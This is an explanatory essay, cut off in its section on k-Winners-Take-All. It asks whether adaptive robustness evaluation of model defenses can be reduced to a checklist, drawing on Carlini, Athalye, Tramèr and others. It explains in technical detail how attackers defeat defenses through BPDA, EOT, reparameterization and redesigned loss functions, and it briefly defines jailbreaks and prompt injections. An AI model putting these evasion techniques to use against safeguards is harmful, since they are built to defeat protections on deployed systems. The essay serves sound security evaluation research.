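# Can adaptive robustness evaluation be written down as a procedure?

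## Adaptive evaluation and the two positions on it

An adaptive robustness evaluation tests a defense for an AI model by attacking it with knowledge of how the defense works. In this literature, a defense is any change to a model, or to the system around it, that is meant to stop inputs designed to make the model fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that other researchers quickly showed most published defenses to be ineffective, and it attributes much of the problem to the difficulty of testing. Researchers disagree on whether the test can be written down as a procedure, or whether the only useful instruction is to try hard to break the defense.

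### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

Much of the theory comes from work on image classifiers. An attacker takes a photograph that the classifier labels correctly, changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and gets a wrong label. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Formally, for an input $x$ with true label $y$, a classifier $f$, a distance measure $D$ and a limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the change, the altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example if $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$ and $f(x') \neq y$. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) often uses a limit of 0.031 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

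Language models brought two more kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden in data the model reads, such as an email or a web page, that divert it from its user's task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by who attacks whom. The user attacks the model's designer in a jailbreak, while in a prompt injection an outsider attacks the user, for instance to have private data sent out or files deleted. Neither definition contains anything like $\epsilon$, since the attacker may write any text that works. Success is also harder to score than a wrong label. Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or targets on which the attack achieves its stated goal, and often use a second model, called a judge model,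 to decide automatically whether an attack succeeded.

### Threat models

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker the defense is meant to withstand. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defense, because without it either no experiment could contradict the claim or any experiment could.

Attackers' goals differ by application. A malware author wants a malicious program to be classified as benign, and there may be no attacker who wants the opposite error. Capabilities are the limits on what the attacker may change. For images the limit is $\epsilon$, and for malware it is the condition that the altered program still does its damage. These limits also apply to the people testing the defense. If its designers claim robustness to changes of at most 1.5 in Euclidean distance, an attack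 that exceeds this distance but is small by some other measure may be informative, but it does not disprove the claim.

Attacks are usually divided by the attacker's knowledge into white-box and black-box. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. Nasr and colleagues further distinguish black-box attackers who see the model's probabilities from those who see only the finished text. Because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, a defense that truly withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but a defense that withstands black-box attackers may not withstand white-box ones.

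### Projected gradient descent

Gradients are what make white-box access so valuable against image classifiers. The basic attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write as an update that the attacker repeats many times. When each pixel may move by at most $\epsilon$, the update is

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

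Here $x_i$ is the image after $i$ steps and $y$ is its correct label. $L$ is the loss function, the number that the attack optimizes as a stand-in for success. The usual choice, cross-entropy, grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} L$ gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel's value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $B$ is the set of all images within $\epsilon$ of the original, and $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ moves any pixel outside that range to the nearest permitted value. The attack begins at a random point in $B$ and might run for 1,000 steps. Each step tries to raise the loss, even though the method is called gradient descent.

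The update is not guaranteed to find an adversarial example where one exists. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to a few coarse levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for the search. The defense has made gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking.

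### Why a failed attack gives only an upper bound

Ordinary accuracy is an average, and a few hundred test images give a fair estimate of it. Robust accuracy is a worst case. It is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest allowed attack, so an input counts only if it survives everything the threat model permits:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\ c(a, x)$$

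Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all allowed attacks, and $c(a, x)$ is 1 if the model still classifies $x$ correctly after attack $a$ and 0 otherwise. A single successful attack makes the minimum for that input 0.

Random testing is no substitute for adaptive evaluation. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of producing a failure, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for one.

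No evaluator can run every attack in $\mathcal{A}$, and the minimum accuracy over the few that are run is never lower than the minimum over all of them. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Running more attacks can lower the measured figure but not raise it.

How an evaluator combines the attacks also matters. Suppose a model correctly classifies five inputs when they are not attacked. Attack A makes it misclassify inputs 1 and 2, and attack B makes it misclassify inputs 3 and 4.

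| Input | After attack A | After attack B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 3 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | correct | correct | correct |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 20% |

An evaluator who measures accuracy under each attack separately and reports the lower figure gets 60%. A real attacker would use whichever attack works on each input, and the model would get only one input in five right. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues both recommend taking the worst case per input for this reason. The gap is usually smaller than in this example, and Carlini and colleagues note that the single strongest attack often gives a figure very close to the per-input one. The 20% is also only an upper bound, because a third attack that breaks input 5 would reduce it to zero.

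Some methods can prove a lower bound on robustness by showing that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of a given input. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2019 that these methods often worked only on specially built networks, and that the robustness they certified was often orders of magnitude below what the best unproven defenses appeared to have. Each proof also covered only the specific inputs checked. For defenses without such proofs, the evidence of robustness is that attacks on them have failed.

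### Adaptive attacks and Kerckhoffs's principle

The choice of attacks therefore determines how informative the number is. A static attack is fixed before the attacker sees the defense. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, uses a toy cipher to explain why beating static attacks proves so little. The cipher shifts every letter forward by 13 places, and the attack shifts it back by 13. If the designer changes the shift to 14, the known attack fails every time, but the cipher is as weak as before. Carlini adds that there are often thousands of ways to subtly break any fixed attack, however powerful.

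Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defense has been completely specified, using knowledge of the defense and limited only by the threat model. If the designers change the defense in response to an attack, that attack is no longer adaptive, and somebody has to attack the new version. Testing practice still falls short of this standard. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that most security evaluations of AI agents, models that act through software tools, use a fixed attack strategy.

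The assumption that the attacker knows the design predates machine learning. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, traces it to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy stole the system, so its security had to depend on the key alone. Claude Shannon later restated the assumption as "the enemy knows the system."

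Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the principle to computers in a 1975 paper, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces for students in *Principles*. They argued that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret, and that an open design lets many reviewers examine it. They also noted a dissenting view, common among people used to military security, that a secret design may still make breaking in harder and especially increase the risk of getting caught. That is a fair point about running a system, but secrecy is a poor basis for measuring robustness because the result would hold only as long as the design stayed secret.

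Carlini and colleagues consider a secret legitimate if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

### Three meanings of "actionable"

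Carlini and colleagues concede that general advice of this kind is hard to turn into "specific, actionable items". "Actionable" can mean at least three things here, and a proposal may be actionable in one sense but not the others.

A procedure can mean steps that a person can follow. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out such a protocol for defenses that vet an agent's actions. The protocol specifies which defenses to attack, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security cases, four families of attack, and the quantities to measure, including how much useful work the defended agent still does. It also states in advance what either outcome would mean. Someone new to the work could follow much of this as written, but one of the four families is "adaptive string optimization against the deployed monitor", and they would still have to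 work out what to optimize against each monitor.

"Procedure" can mean a program that runs without a person. PGD with fixed settings is already such a program, since it takes a model and some images and returns a number. *Claudini* (2026) goes further and proposes that attacks designed by AI agents become the minimum bar for evaluating defenses.

"Procedure" can also mean a test of whether an evaluation was good enough. White-box attackers have every option that black-box attackers have, so if a black-box attack succeeds more often than the white-box one, the white-box attack was carried out badly. This check exposes a bad evaluation but doesn't supply a better one. An evaluation that passes may still be flawed, since Athalye and colleagues warn that such signs may not cover every case of masked gradients.

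A program running unattended can report 95% robust accuracy for a worthless defense, without any sign in its output that the gradients were masked. A careful team can also complete every step on a list and still have no way of knowing whether to stop there.

### The case for writing the procedure down

Evaluations tend to go wrong in the same ways. Seven of the nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined seemed strong because of a form of gradient masking, which often leaves visible signs. Carlini and colleagues included an item in their 2019 checklist only if it would have revealed the flaw in several broken evaluations they knew of. They also report that many defenses fell to existing attacks without any modification. Tramèr and colleagues state that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", but they also found that the technical tools for a proper evaluation already existed, and they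 called the problem methodological. A written procedure has some chance of correcting methodological errors.

There is also a practical argument for a written procedure. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted one paper that re-evaluated existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. If only a skilled attack by outsiders counts as evidence, most defenses will never have any. Reviewers also have little way to check whether a team tried hard, but they can check whether it ran a listed test. In the slides for a 2018 conference talk, Athalye and colleagues wrote that "actionable advice requires specific, concrete examples."

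### The case against

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal. One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but establishing the claim requires showing that no attack in $\mathcal{A}$ succeeds, and any number of failed attacks still leaves the rest of $\mathcal{A}$ untried. Saltzer and Schroeder had already attributed the lack of any complete method for building secure systems to the "negative quality" of the requirement. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues generally that observation can show a system to be insecure but never secure. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, likewise treats "this system is secure" as a universal claim that no amount of evidence confirms.

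The cipher story suggests a further, more damaging objection. Once somebody publishes a procedure, designers can adjust their defenses to pass it. The procedure is then a static attack, fixed before the defense existed. Carlini accordingly calls an evaluation "fundamentally flawed" if it includes every recommended test but no attempt to defeat the specific defense. Others list steps, but Nasr and colleagues state an aim: an evaluation should "try as hard as possible to break the defense" and fail to break it.

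The negative-goal argument applies to experts as well as to checklists, because no finite amount of expert effort establishes robustness if no finite list of failed attacks does. An expert who gives up after a month has also found only an upper bound on robustness. Careful advocates of checklists do not claim that completing one establishes robustness. Carlini and colleagues describe their items as "neither necessary nor sufficient", and the slides that ask for concrete examples also warn against "going through the motions". Herley's analysis shows that refuting a claim that some measure is necessary for security requires a system known to be secure without it, which observation cannot supply. If the same holds for the steps of an evaluation, evaluators will learn from experience when a list of required steps is too short, but rarely when it is too long.

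The other objection, that attacks fitted to a defense find failures an earlier procedure misses, could favor the expert over the list. Researchers can test this claim one defense at a time by running the procedure, having skilled attackers try to break the same defense under the same threat model, and comparing the robust accuracy each finds. The procedure has captured most of what the experts know how to do if both figures are near 60% on defense after defense, including ones designed after the procedure appeared, but not if the experts keep getting 20%.

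## The warning signs of 2018 and the checklist of 2019

The case for a written procedure is strongest if defenses fail for a few known reasons and each reason has its own remedy. The best early evidence for this came in 2018, when Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defenses accepted that year by the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, each under its own threat model. All nine claimed white-box robustness. The researchers left out two defenses that came with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Seven of the nine defenses relied on masked gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

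### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

During training, a network can learn to mask its gradients even when nothing in its design suggests it will. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" only for masking that a defense's design necessarily causes, and they found three kinds.

Shattered gradients are gradients that are missing or wrong. They usually come from a step with no useful derivative, such as the pixel rounding described earlier, but numerical instability can also cause them.

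Stochastic gradients come from defenses that randomly change the input or the network each time they classify an image. An attacker who computes the gradient for one random change learns how to fool the model under that change, but the next change will be different.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defenses that run a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. Differentiating through this loop requires multiplying many terms together, and the product tends to shrink to nearly zero or become extremely large.

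### Five signs of masking

An evaluator can notice masked gradients before knowing their cause. In three of the five signs that Athalye and colleagues list, a stronger attack does worse than a weaker one, so it must have failed to find adversarial examples that exist. The first is the case already mentioned, in which black-box attacks beat white-box ones. In the second, a single large step beats an attack that takes many small steps. In the third, random sampling of 100,000 or more points within the limit finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.

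The other two signs concern the limit $\epsilon$. A much larger $\epsilon$ should give a much higher success rate. With no limit, the attack should succeed every time, since the attacker could replace the image with one from another class.

Some of the nine papers already showed these signs in their own results. The thermometer encoding paper, whose defense recodes pixel values, reported 80% robust accuracy under a white-box attack. It also reported that a weaker transfer attack, which builds adversarial examples on a different model and then tries them on the defended one, cut accuracy to 67%. The Defense-GAN paper, whose defense replaces each image with a similar one from an image generator, tested an attack that could change images without limit. The attack still fooled the most vulnerable version of the model only 30% of the time, and the strongest version less than 5%.

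The five signs don't show which kind of obfuscated gradient is responsible, so the evaluator has to study how the defense works to find out.

### Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA)

To handle shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues run the real defense when computing the model's output, but replace it with a differentiable approximation when computing the gradient. They call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

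The simplest case is a defense that cleans up an image with a function $g$ before passing it to an ordinary classifier $f$. By the chain rule, the gradient of $f(g(x))$ is the gradient of $f$ at the cleaned image multiplied by the derivative of $g$, and it is this last factor that is missing or useless. But a good cleaning function changes a normal image very little, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the derivative of $x$ with respect to itself is 1. The attacker therefore leaves the factor out:

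$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The result is slightly wrong at every step, and the attack often needs more iterations, but over many steps the errors do little harm.

When a non-differentiable step changes its input a lot, the attacker has to find a stand-in that resembles it. Thermometer encoding turns a pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 into $l$ digits, where digit $k$ is 1 if $x > k/l$ and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is useless. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp:

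$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$$

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the designers' own attack had left 50% accuracy at a limit of 0.031, and BPDA left 0%. The designers' 80% figure was for a version that added adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. BPDA reduced that version's accuracy to 30%, less than adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

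The stand-in should be used only to compute gradients. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the model's output, the attack became many times weaker against thermometer encoding and failed completely against another defense, PixelDefend.

### Expectation over transformation (EOT)

For stochastic gradients, the attacker looks for an image that fools the model on average over its random draws. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and other coauthors had introduced in 2017, relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. If the defense applies a random transformation $t$ drawn from a distribution $T$, then

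$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T} f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T} \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

and the attacker estimates the right-hand side from $k$ fresh draws at every step.

One defense randomly resized each image and padded it with zeros. Its designers attacked it using a small fixed set of resizing patterns, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten random draws.

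Another defense, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off parts of the network. Averaging over ten random draws gave the attackers useful gradients, but they also had to fix a numerical fault, because the defense made the gradient computation divide by numbers very close to zero. Neither technique includes a check for this kind of fault.

### How well the remedies matched the causes

Athalye and colleagues get around vanishing and exploding gradients by reparameterization. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is a differentiable function whose outputs the defense $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attacker then searches over $z$ and never has to differentiate through the defense's loop.

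The table gives each defense's accuracy after the attack. Where the designers had also combined a defense with adversarial training, the figure is for the defense alone. The defenses were tested on different datasets and with different limits, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

| Defense | Kind of gradient | What defeated it | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | BPDA | 0% |
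| Input transformations | shattered | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | high-confidence examples | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | EOT and a numerical repair | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | BPDA, in part | 55% |

The attack techniques match the kinds of gradient less closely than the paper's scheme suggests. In four of the seven cases, the technique proposed for a defense's kind of gradient broke the defense. PixelDefend has vanishing gradients, for which the paper proposes reparameterization, but the attackers used BPDA. Reparameterization would have defeated a perfect version of Defense-GAN, but it failed against the real one, which worked imperfectly and shifted the attackers' images slightly. BPDA then succeeded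 on only 45% of images.

The attackers used none of their three techniques against local intrinsic dimensionality, a score for detecting adversarial examples. Its designers had argued that it was hard to evade, though they had not proposed it as a defense. The attackers ignored the detector and generated adversarial examples that the undefended classifier misclassified with high confidence. The detector classified 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

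Still, a few techniques accounted for most of the successful attacks, and applying them was apparently not the slow part. Carlini and colleagues report that the attackers spent five times longer reimplementing the defenses than evaluating them. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a procedure, but Athalye and colleagues developed and demonstrated the techniques on the same nine defenses. Later defenses are a fairer test of whether the techniques are enough, and by 2020 attackers were breaking defenses whose designers had already used BPDA and EOT in their own evaluations.

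Two of the nine defenses, both forms of adversarial training, kept the robustness they had claimed. The stronger, by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031, and its designers had tested for all five warning signs themselves. The other kept 15% at a smaller limit of 0.015.

### From a talk to a checklist

Carlini turned a conference talk about this work into a page of recommendations in May 2018. He made trying to defeat the specific defense a prerequisite, then listed attacks to run and results to check. The page now opens with a notice that the advice is out of date and that the 2019 paper contains "strictly more information".

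The advice on how many iterations to run changed between 2018 and 2019. The 2018 page suggests 1,000 as a safe starting point for a gradient attack, because Carlini had always seen attacks on CIFAR-10 converge within that number at the usual limit. By 2019, Carlini and colleagues could cite a case that had needed a million. In their checklist, they give no number and instead ask evaluators to confirm that doubling the iterations does not raise the attack's success rate, so the number required depends on the defense.

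The 2019 checklist has 25 headings in three tiers. The first tier has nine headings on common severe flaws, any one of which probably invalidates the whole evaluation. Its advice includes stating a threat model, attacking adaptively, releasing the code and the trained model, reporting accuracy on unaltered inputs, and running basic sanity tests. The second tier has nine headings on common pitfalls, many of which matter only for certain designs. It includes BPDA, under defenses with non-differentiable parts, and averaging over randomness. The third tier has seven headings on special cases, such as checking whether a proof of robustness is possible or whether the defense works on anything besides images.

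### What the items catch

The 2019 checklist repeats all five warning signs from 2018 and gives more advice on what to do about them. If an iterative attack does worse than a single-step one, the evaluator should plot the loss at each iteration. A loss that does not improve steadily often means the step size is too large.

Another sanity test is whether a large enough perturbation reduces accuracy to chance. If every pixel may move by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn any image into the same solid gray, and no classifier can do better than guessing, which on CIFAR-10 means 10% accuracy. A reader who sees a higher accuracy at that limit knows, without running any code, that the attack failed.

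The doubling test catches attacks that stopped too early, but it doesn't catch defenses that mask their gradients completely. When the gradient is exactly zero, the PGD update doesn't change the image, so 2,000 iterations achieve no more than 1,000 and the defense passes the test.

Gradient-free attacks cover that blind spot. They use only the model's outputs, so they should succeed less often than attacks that use gradients, and only rarely on an image where a gradient attack failed. If they do better, the gradients are probably masked. Some of these attacks need the model's confidence values, which a defense can hide, so the checklist also includes a "hard-label" attack that needs only the predicted class. Most gradient-free attacks available in 2019 failed against randomized defenses, so for those defenses the evaluator fixes the random draw and attacks again. If the attack still fails,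 it probably contains a mistake, since randomness can no longer be the cause.

Designers often change a model for reasons unrelated to robustness, for example to undo a side effect of the defense. The checklist suggests removing the parts that are supposed to provide robustness and attacking what remains. If the model still looks robust, one of the incidental changes is interfering with the attack.

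The checklist also says that evaluators who invent an attack for a particular defense should first try it on a model known to be weak, because it is easy to design an attack that doesn't work on any model. They should also test a model with attacks other than the one used to train it, because the model may have learned to resist only that one.

In nearly all of these tests, the evaluator knows beforehand what a sound evaluation would show. The item on adaptive attacks gives no such expected result. Evaluators are to give the attacks access to the whole defense, focus on the strongest attacks for that defense, and change the loss function "as appropriate". Working out what is appropriate is most of the job. The paper's fuller advice is to ask what attack could possibly defeat the defense and why existing attacks might fail against it, which is close to telling evaluators to try hard.

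### Why the authors distrust their own list

Carlini and colleagues argue that passing every item is "neither necessary nor sufficient". It is not sufficient because the items come from past failures. They think that completely ineffective defenses satisfying the whole list probably exist, and they expected the common flaws of 2019 to be replaced by others. It is not necessary because some of the strongest defenses of the time did not meet every item. Their example is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which had also held up best against the attacks of Athalye and colleagues.

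The first item on the list is "Do not mindlessly follow this list". It is listed among the severe flaws, ahead of the threat model. Reviewers cannot check whether a team has obeyed it, but Carlini and colleagues included it because an evaluator can satisfy the wording of many items with very little evidence. For instance, running PGD alongside the basic iterative method adds a row to the results table, but the two attacks differ mainly in PGD's random starting point. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of different attacks, each tuned to the defense, to a "massive table" of similar ones that nobody has adapted.

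They also called the checklist a living document and said they would update it periodically as flaws changed, but they seem hardly to have done so. The changelog has two entries, one for the first version and one, two days later, explaining the order of the authors' names. It lists no new or revised checklist items. The source text did later gain a paragraph, not listed in the changelog, on why threat models do not normally limit an attacker's computing power. The checklist that people cite is essentially a record of the flaws its authors knew about in February 2019.

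### A defense paper fills in the list

In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) propose a variant of adversarial training in which a second neural network learns to generate the attacks while the classifier learns to resist them. In an appendix, they answer each of the five warning signs of 2018 and then 15 points from the 2019 checklist. They skip the checklist's warning against following it mindlessly and its item on releasing code and trained models, although they promise to release the code after acceptance.

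The one-sentence answer on adaptive attacks lists three attacks. PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, an earlier gradient-based method, are standard. The third is the attack network used to train the defense. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, at a limit of 0.031, for a version of the defense whose attack network takes two steps.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.35% |
| Random noise | 83.10% |
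| Carlini–Wagner | 57.07% |
| PGD, 20 iterations | 54.32% |
| The defense's own attack network | 52.71% |
| PGD, 100 iterations | 52.12% |

These results do not suggest that the defense is weak. Jiang and colleagues point out that their method leaves the final classifier unmodified, with no random or non-differentiable parts. Standard gradient attacks may therefore not have needed adapting, and an expert who thought hard about the defense might have chosen the same ones. But the only attack designed for this model was the one it had trained against, and the checklist warns against relying on such attacks.

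The example shows that the item's wording lets a team answer just by naming attacks. A reader can't tell from such an answer whether the team spent a month looking for the defense's weak point or ran the tools it already had. The convergence item gives readers more to check. Raising PGD from 20 to 100 iterations lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, so a reader of the table can see that 20 were too few and ask what 1,000 would do.

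### The list as an audit: Sabre

The checklist has also been used to audit someone else's evaluation. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top conferences in computer security, accepted Sabre, a defense against adversarial examples, for 2024. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) objected that the Sabre paper made mathematically impossible claims and did not follow the recommended guidance on evaluation. Carlini wrote that the paper's own figures were enough to show that the evaluation had been done incorrectly.

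Carlini's full re-examination, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), starts from those published results, which showed clear signs of gradient masking. It traces the masking to a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

Sabre's designers responded by adding a component that their paper had not described. The new component also had a bug, and changing one more line reduced robust accuracy below baseline levels. After Carlini released the first version of the re-examination, the designers changed the defense again, but commenting out one line during the attack returned accuracy to 0%.

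The tests showed that something had gone wrong, and the expert found the faulty line by reading the code. The tests only required comparing the published numbers with what a sound evaluation must show, so someone with no idea for an attack could have done them. Later researchers have automated some of these comparisons. The expert could read the code only because the designers had released it, as the checklist recommends.

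Sabre is in one respect a favorable case for the checklist, because its apparent robustness came from a programming error, and such errors tend to leave contradictions in the results. A defense can also be vulnerable to an attack nobody has thought of, and its published results may then contain no contradictions. But the checklist was five years old when the conference accepted Sabre, and neither the designers nor the reviewers had acted on the contradictions in the paper.

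## Thirteen defenses that had been tested adaptively and still failed

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses whose designers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defenses and found every one less robust than its designers had reported. They conclude from this that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

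The description "tested adaptively" doesn't fully fit some of the thirteen defenses. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, counts three papers without an adaptive attack. According to the detailed evaluations, a fourth has no explicit adaptive analysis in its text, although its code uses a form of BPDA.

### Choosing and attacking the defenses

Tramèr and colleagues chose only defenses accepted at one of three leading machine learning conferences, so independent reviewers had found them sound. Each defense also had to illustrate some idea clearly. If two rested on the same idea, or seemed likely to fail in the same situations, the researchers took only one. They report results for every defense they initially selected. All thirteen design teams had claimed white-box robustness. Twelve confirmed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

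The researchers followed the same routine for each defense. They read the paper for reasons the defense might still be vulnerable, studied its source code, and then tested their hypotheses with small experiments. Next they built a loss function that gradient descent could optimize well, chose an optimization method, ran the attack, and revised it based on what went wrong. They describe these steps in order, including the failures, because earlier papers had usually shown only the final attack. They suspect that showing only the final attack had led designers to copy old attacks without seeing how to change them for a new defense.

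Someone else could follow this routine, so in one sense it is already a procedure. But it doesn't include a method for coming up with a good hypothesis, which was the hard part in several of the thirteen cases.

### Simplicity and six themes

The researchers' main advice is to keep attacks simple. They start with something close to plain gradient descent and add a component only when the simpler version fails. This makes failures easier to diagnose, because an attack with four loss terms and two approximations can fail for many reasons at once.

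Tramèr and colleagues also describe six themes that recur across the thirteen evaluations. One is to attack the whole defense, or something close to it. The sparse Fourier defense compresses each image before classifying it. Its designers created adversarial examples for the classifier alone and showed that compression removed the examples' effect. Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the compression step so that software could compute gradients through it, then attacked both parts together. The median attack changed 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model.

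Another theme is finding the parts of a complicated defense that matter. One defense used three networks and combined four terms into a score for each class. The attackers found that three of the terms hardly varied between classes. Attacking only the fourth reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5%, although they still had to get past a separate detector.

Two themes concern the loss function. Attackers should adapt it to the defense, for example by targeting one specific wrong class instead of any wrong class, and they should make sure it is consistent, a property explained below.

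Another theme is trying different ways to optimize the loss. The Ensemble Diversity defense trains several networks to differ in their predictions, and its designers reported 48% accuracy at a limit of 0.01. They had used several attacks, but three were nearly identical and ran for only 10 steps. Tripling PGD's step size reduced accuracy to 26%, running it for 250 steps reduced accuracy to 10%, and making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the boundary between classes toward the original, reduced it to 0%. Doubling the number of iterations, a test on the 2019 checklist, would probably have shown that the original evaluation was too weak.

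The last theme is defenses combined with adversarial training, which works only if the attack used in training is strong. ME-Net randomly discards pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its adversarially trained version kept 32% accuracy under the new attack, while adversarial training alone gives over 40%. The attack used in training did not average over the random choice of pixels, so the model had probably learned to resist only weak adversarial examples.

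### Consistent loss functions

Earlier work had shown that many evaluations used loss functions that were hard to optimize. Tramèr and colleagues identify a separate problem, which is that the loss may be a poor stand-in for success. In that case even a perfect optimizer can fail. They call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. At a minimum, the input with the highest loss must be a successful attack whenever a successful attack exists. If $B$ is the set of allowed inputs and $S$ is the set of inputs in $B$ that beat the defense, this condition is

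$$S \neq \emptyset \;\Longrightarrow\; \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{x' \in B} L(x') \in S$$

Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, a defense that the researchers at first expected to resist them, shows how a reasonable loss can violate it. In one version, each class $i$ has its own detector, which gives the input a score $h_i(x)$. The defense predicts the class with the highest score and rejects the input if that score is below a threshold. An attacker therefore needs a wrong class to have the highest score and to clear the threshold. The designers' attack maximized the highest score among the wrong classes:

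$$L(x', y) = \max_{i \neq y} h_i(x')$$

Suppose the correct class scores 5 and two wrong classes score 3 and 1, with a threshold of 2. One change to the image gives scores of 9, 8 and 1, which raises the loss from 3 to 8, but the defense still predicts the correct class. Another change gives scores of 3, 4 and 1, which fools the defense but raises the loss only to 4, so an optimizer maximizing this loss would favor the first change.

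The repaired attack picks a wrong class $t$ and maximizes its lead over the other classes, $h_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x')$. In the example, the lead is −1 for the change that fails and +1 for the one that works. Once class $t$ is safely ahead, the attack raises that class's score further to pass the threshold. It repeats this for every wrong class and keeps the best result. Robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, below that of ordinary adversarial training.

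In the defense's other version, an ordinary classifier chooses the class, and only that class's detector checks the input. The designers' loss did not specifically target this detector, so the attack could use up its limited perturbation on detectors that did not affect the result. Targeting the chosen class's detector reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

An evaluator can check on paper whether a loss is consistent, by looking for a way to raise the loss without beating the defense. That makes consistency a good candidate for a written procedure, though the evaluator must first work out exactly what beating the defense requires.

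A consistent loss is not strictly necessary, however. The EMPIR defense takes a majority vote of three networks, and the researchers attacked the average of the networks' probabilities, knowing that this loss was not consistent. If one network is certain of a wrong class and the other two each give that class 40% and the correct class 60%, the average favors the wrong class but the vote is correct. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%. The researchers concluded that their themes are "not hard-and-fast rules".

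### k-Winners-Take-All

The k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) defense tests how much an attacker can do when the designers have deliberately destroyed the gradients. It replaces the activation function, which transforms each layer's outputs before they reach the next layer. The usual activation function, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, instead keep the $k$ largest values in the layer and set the others to zero.

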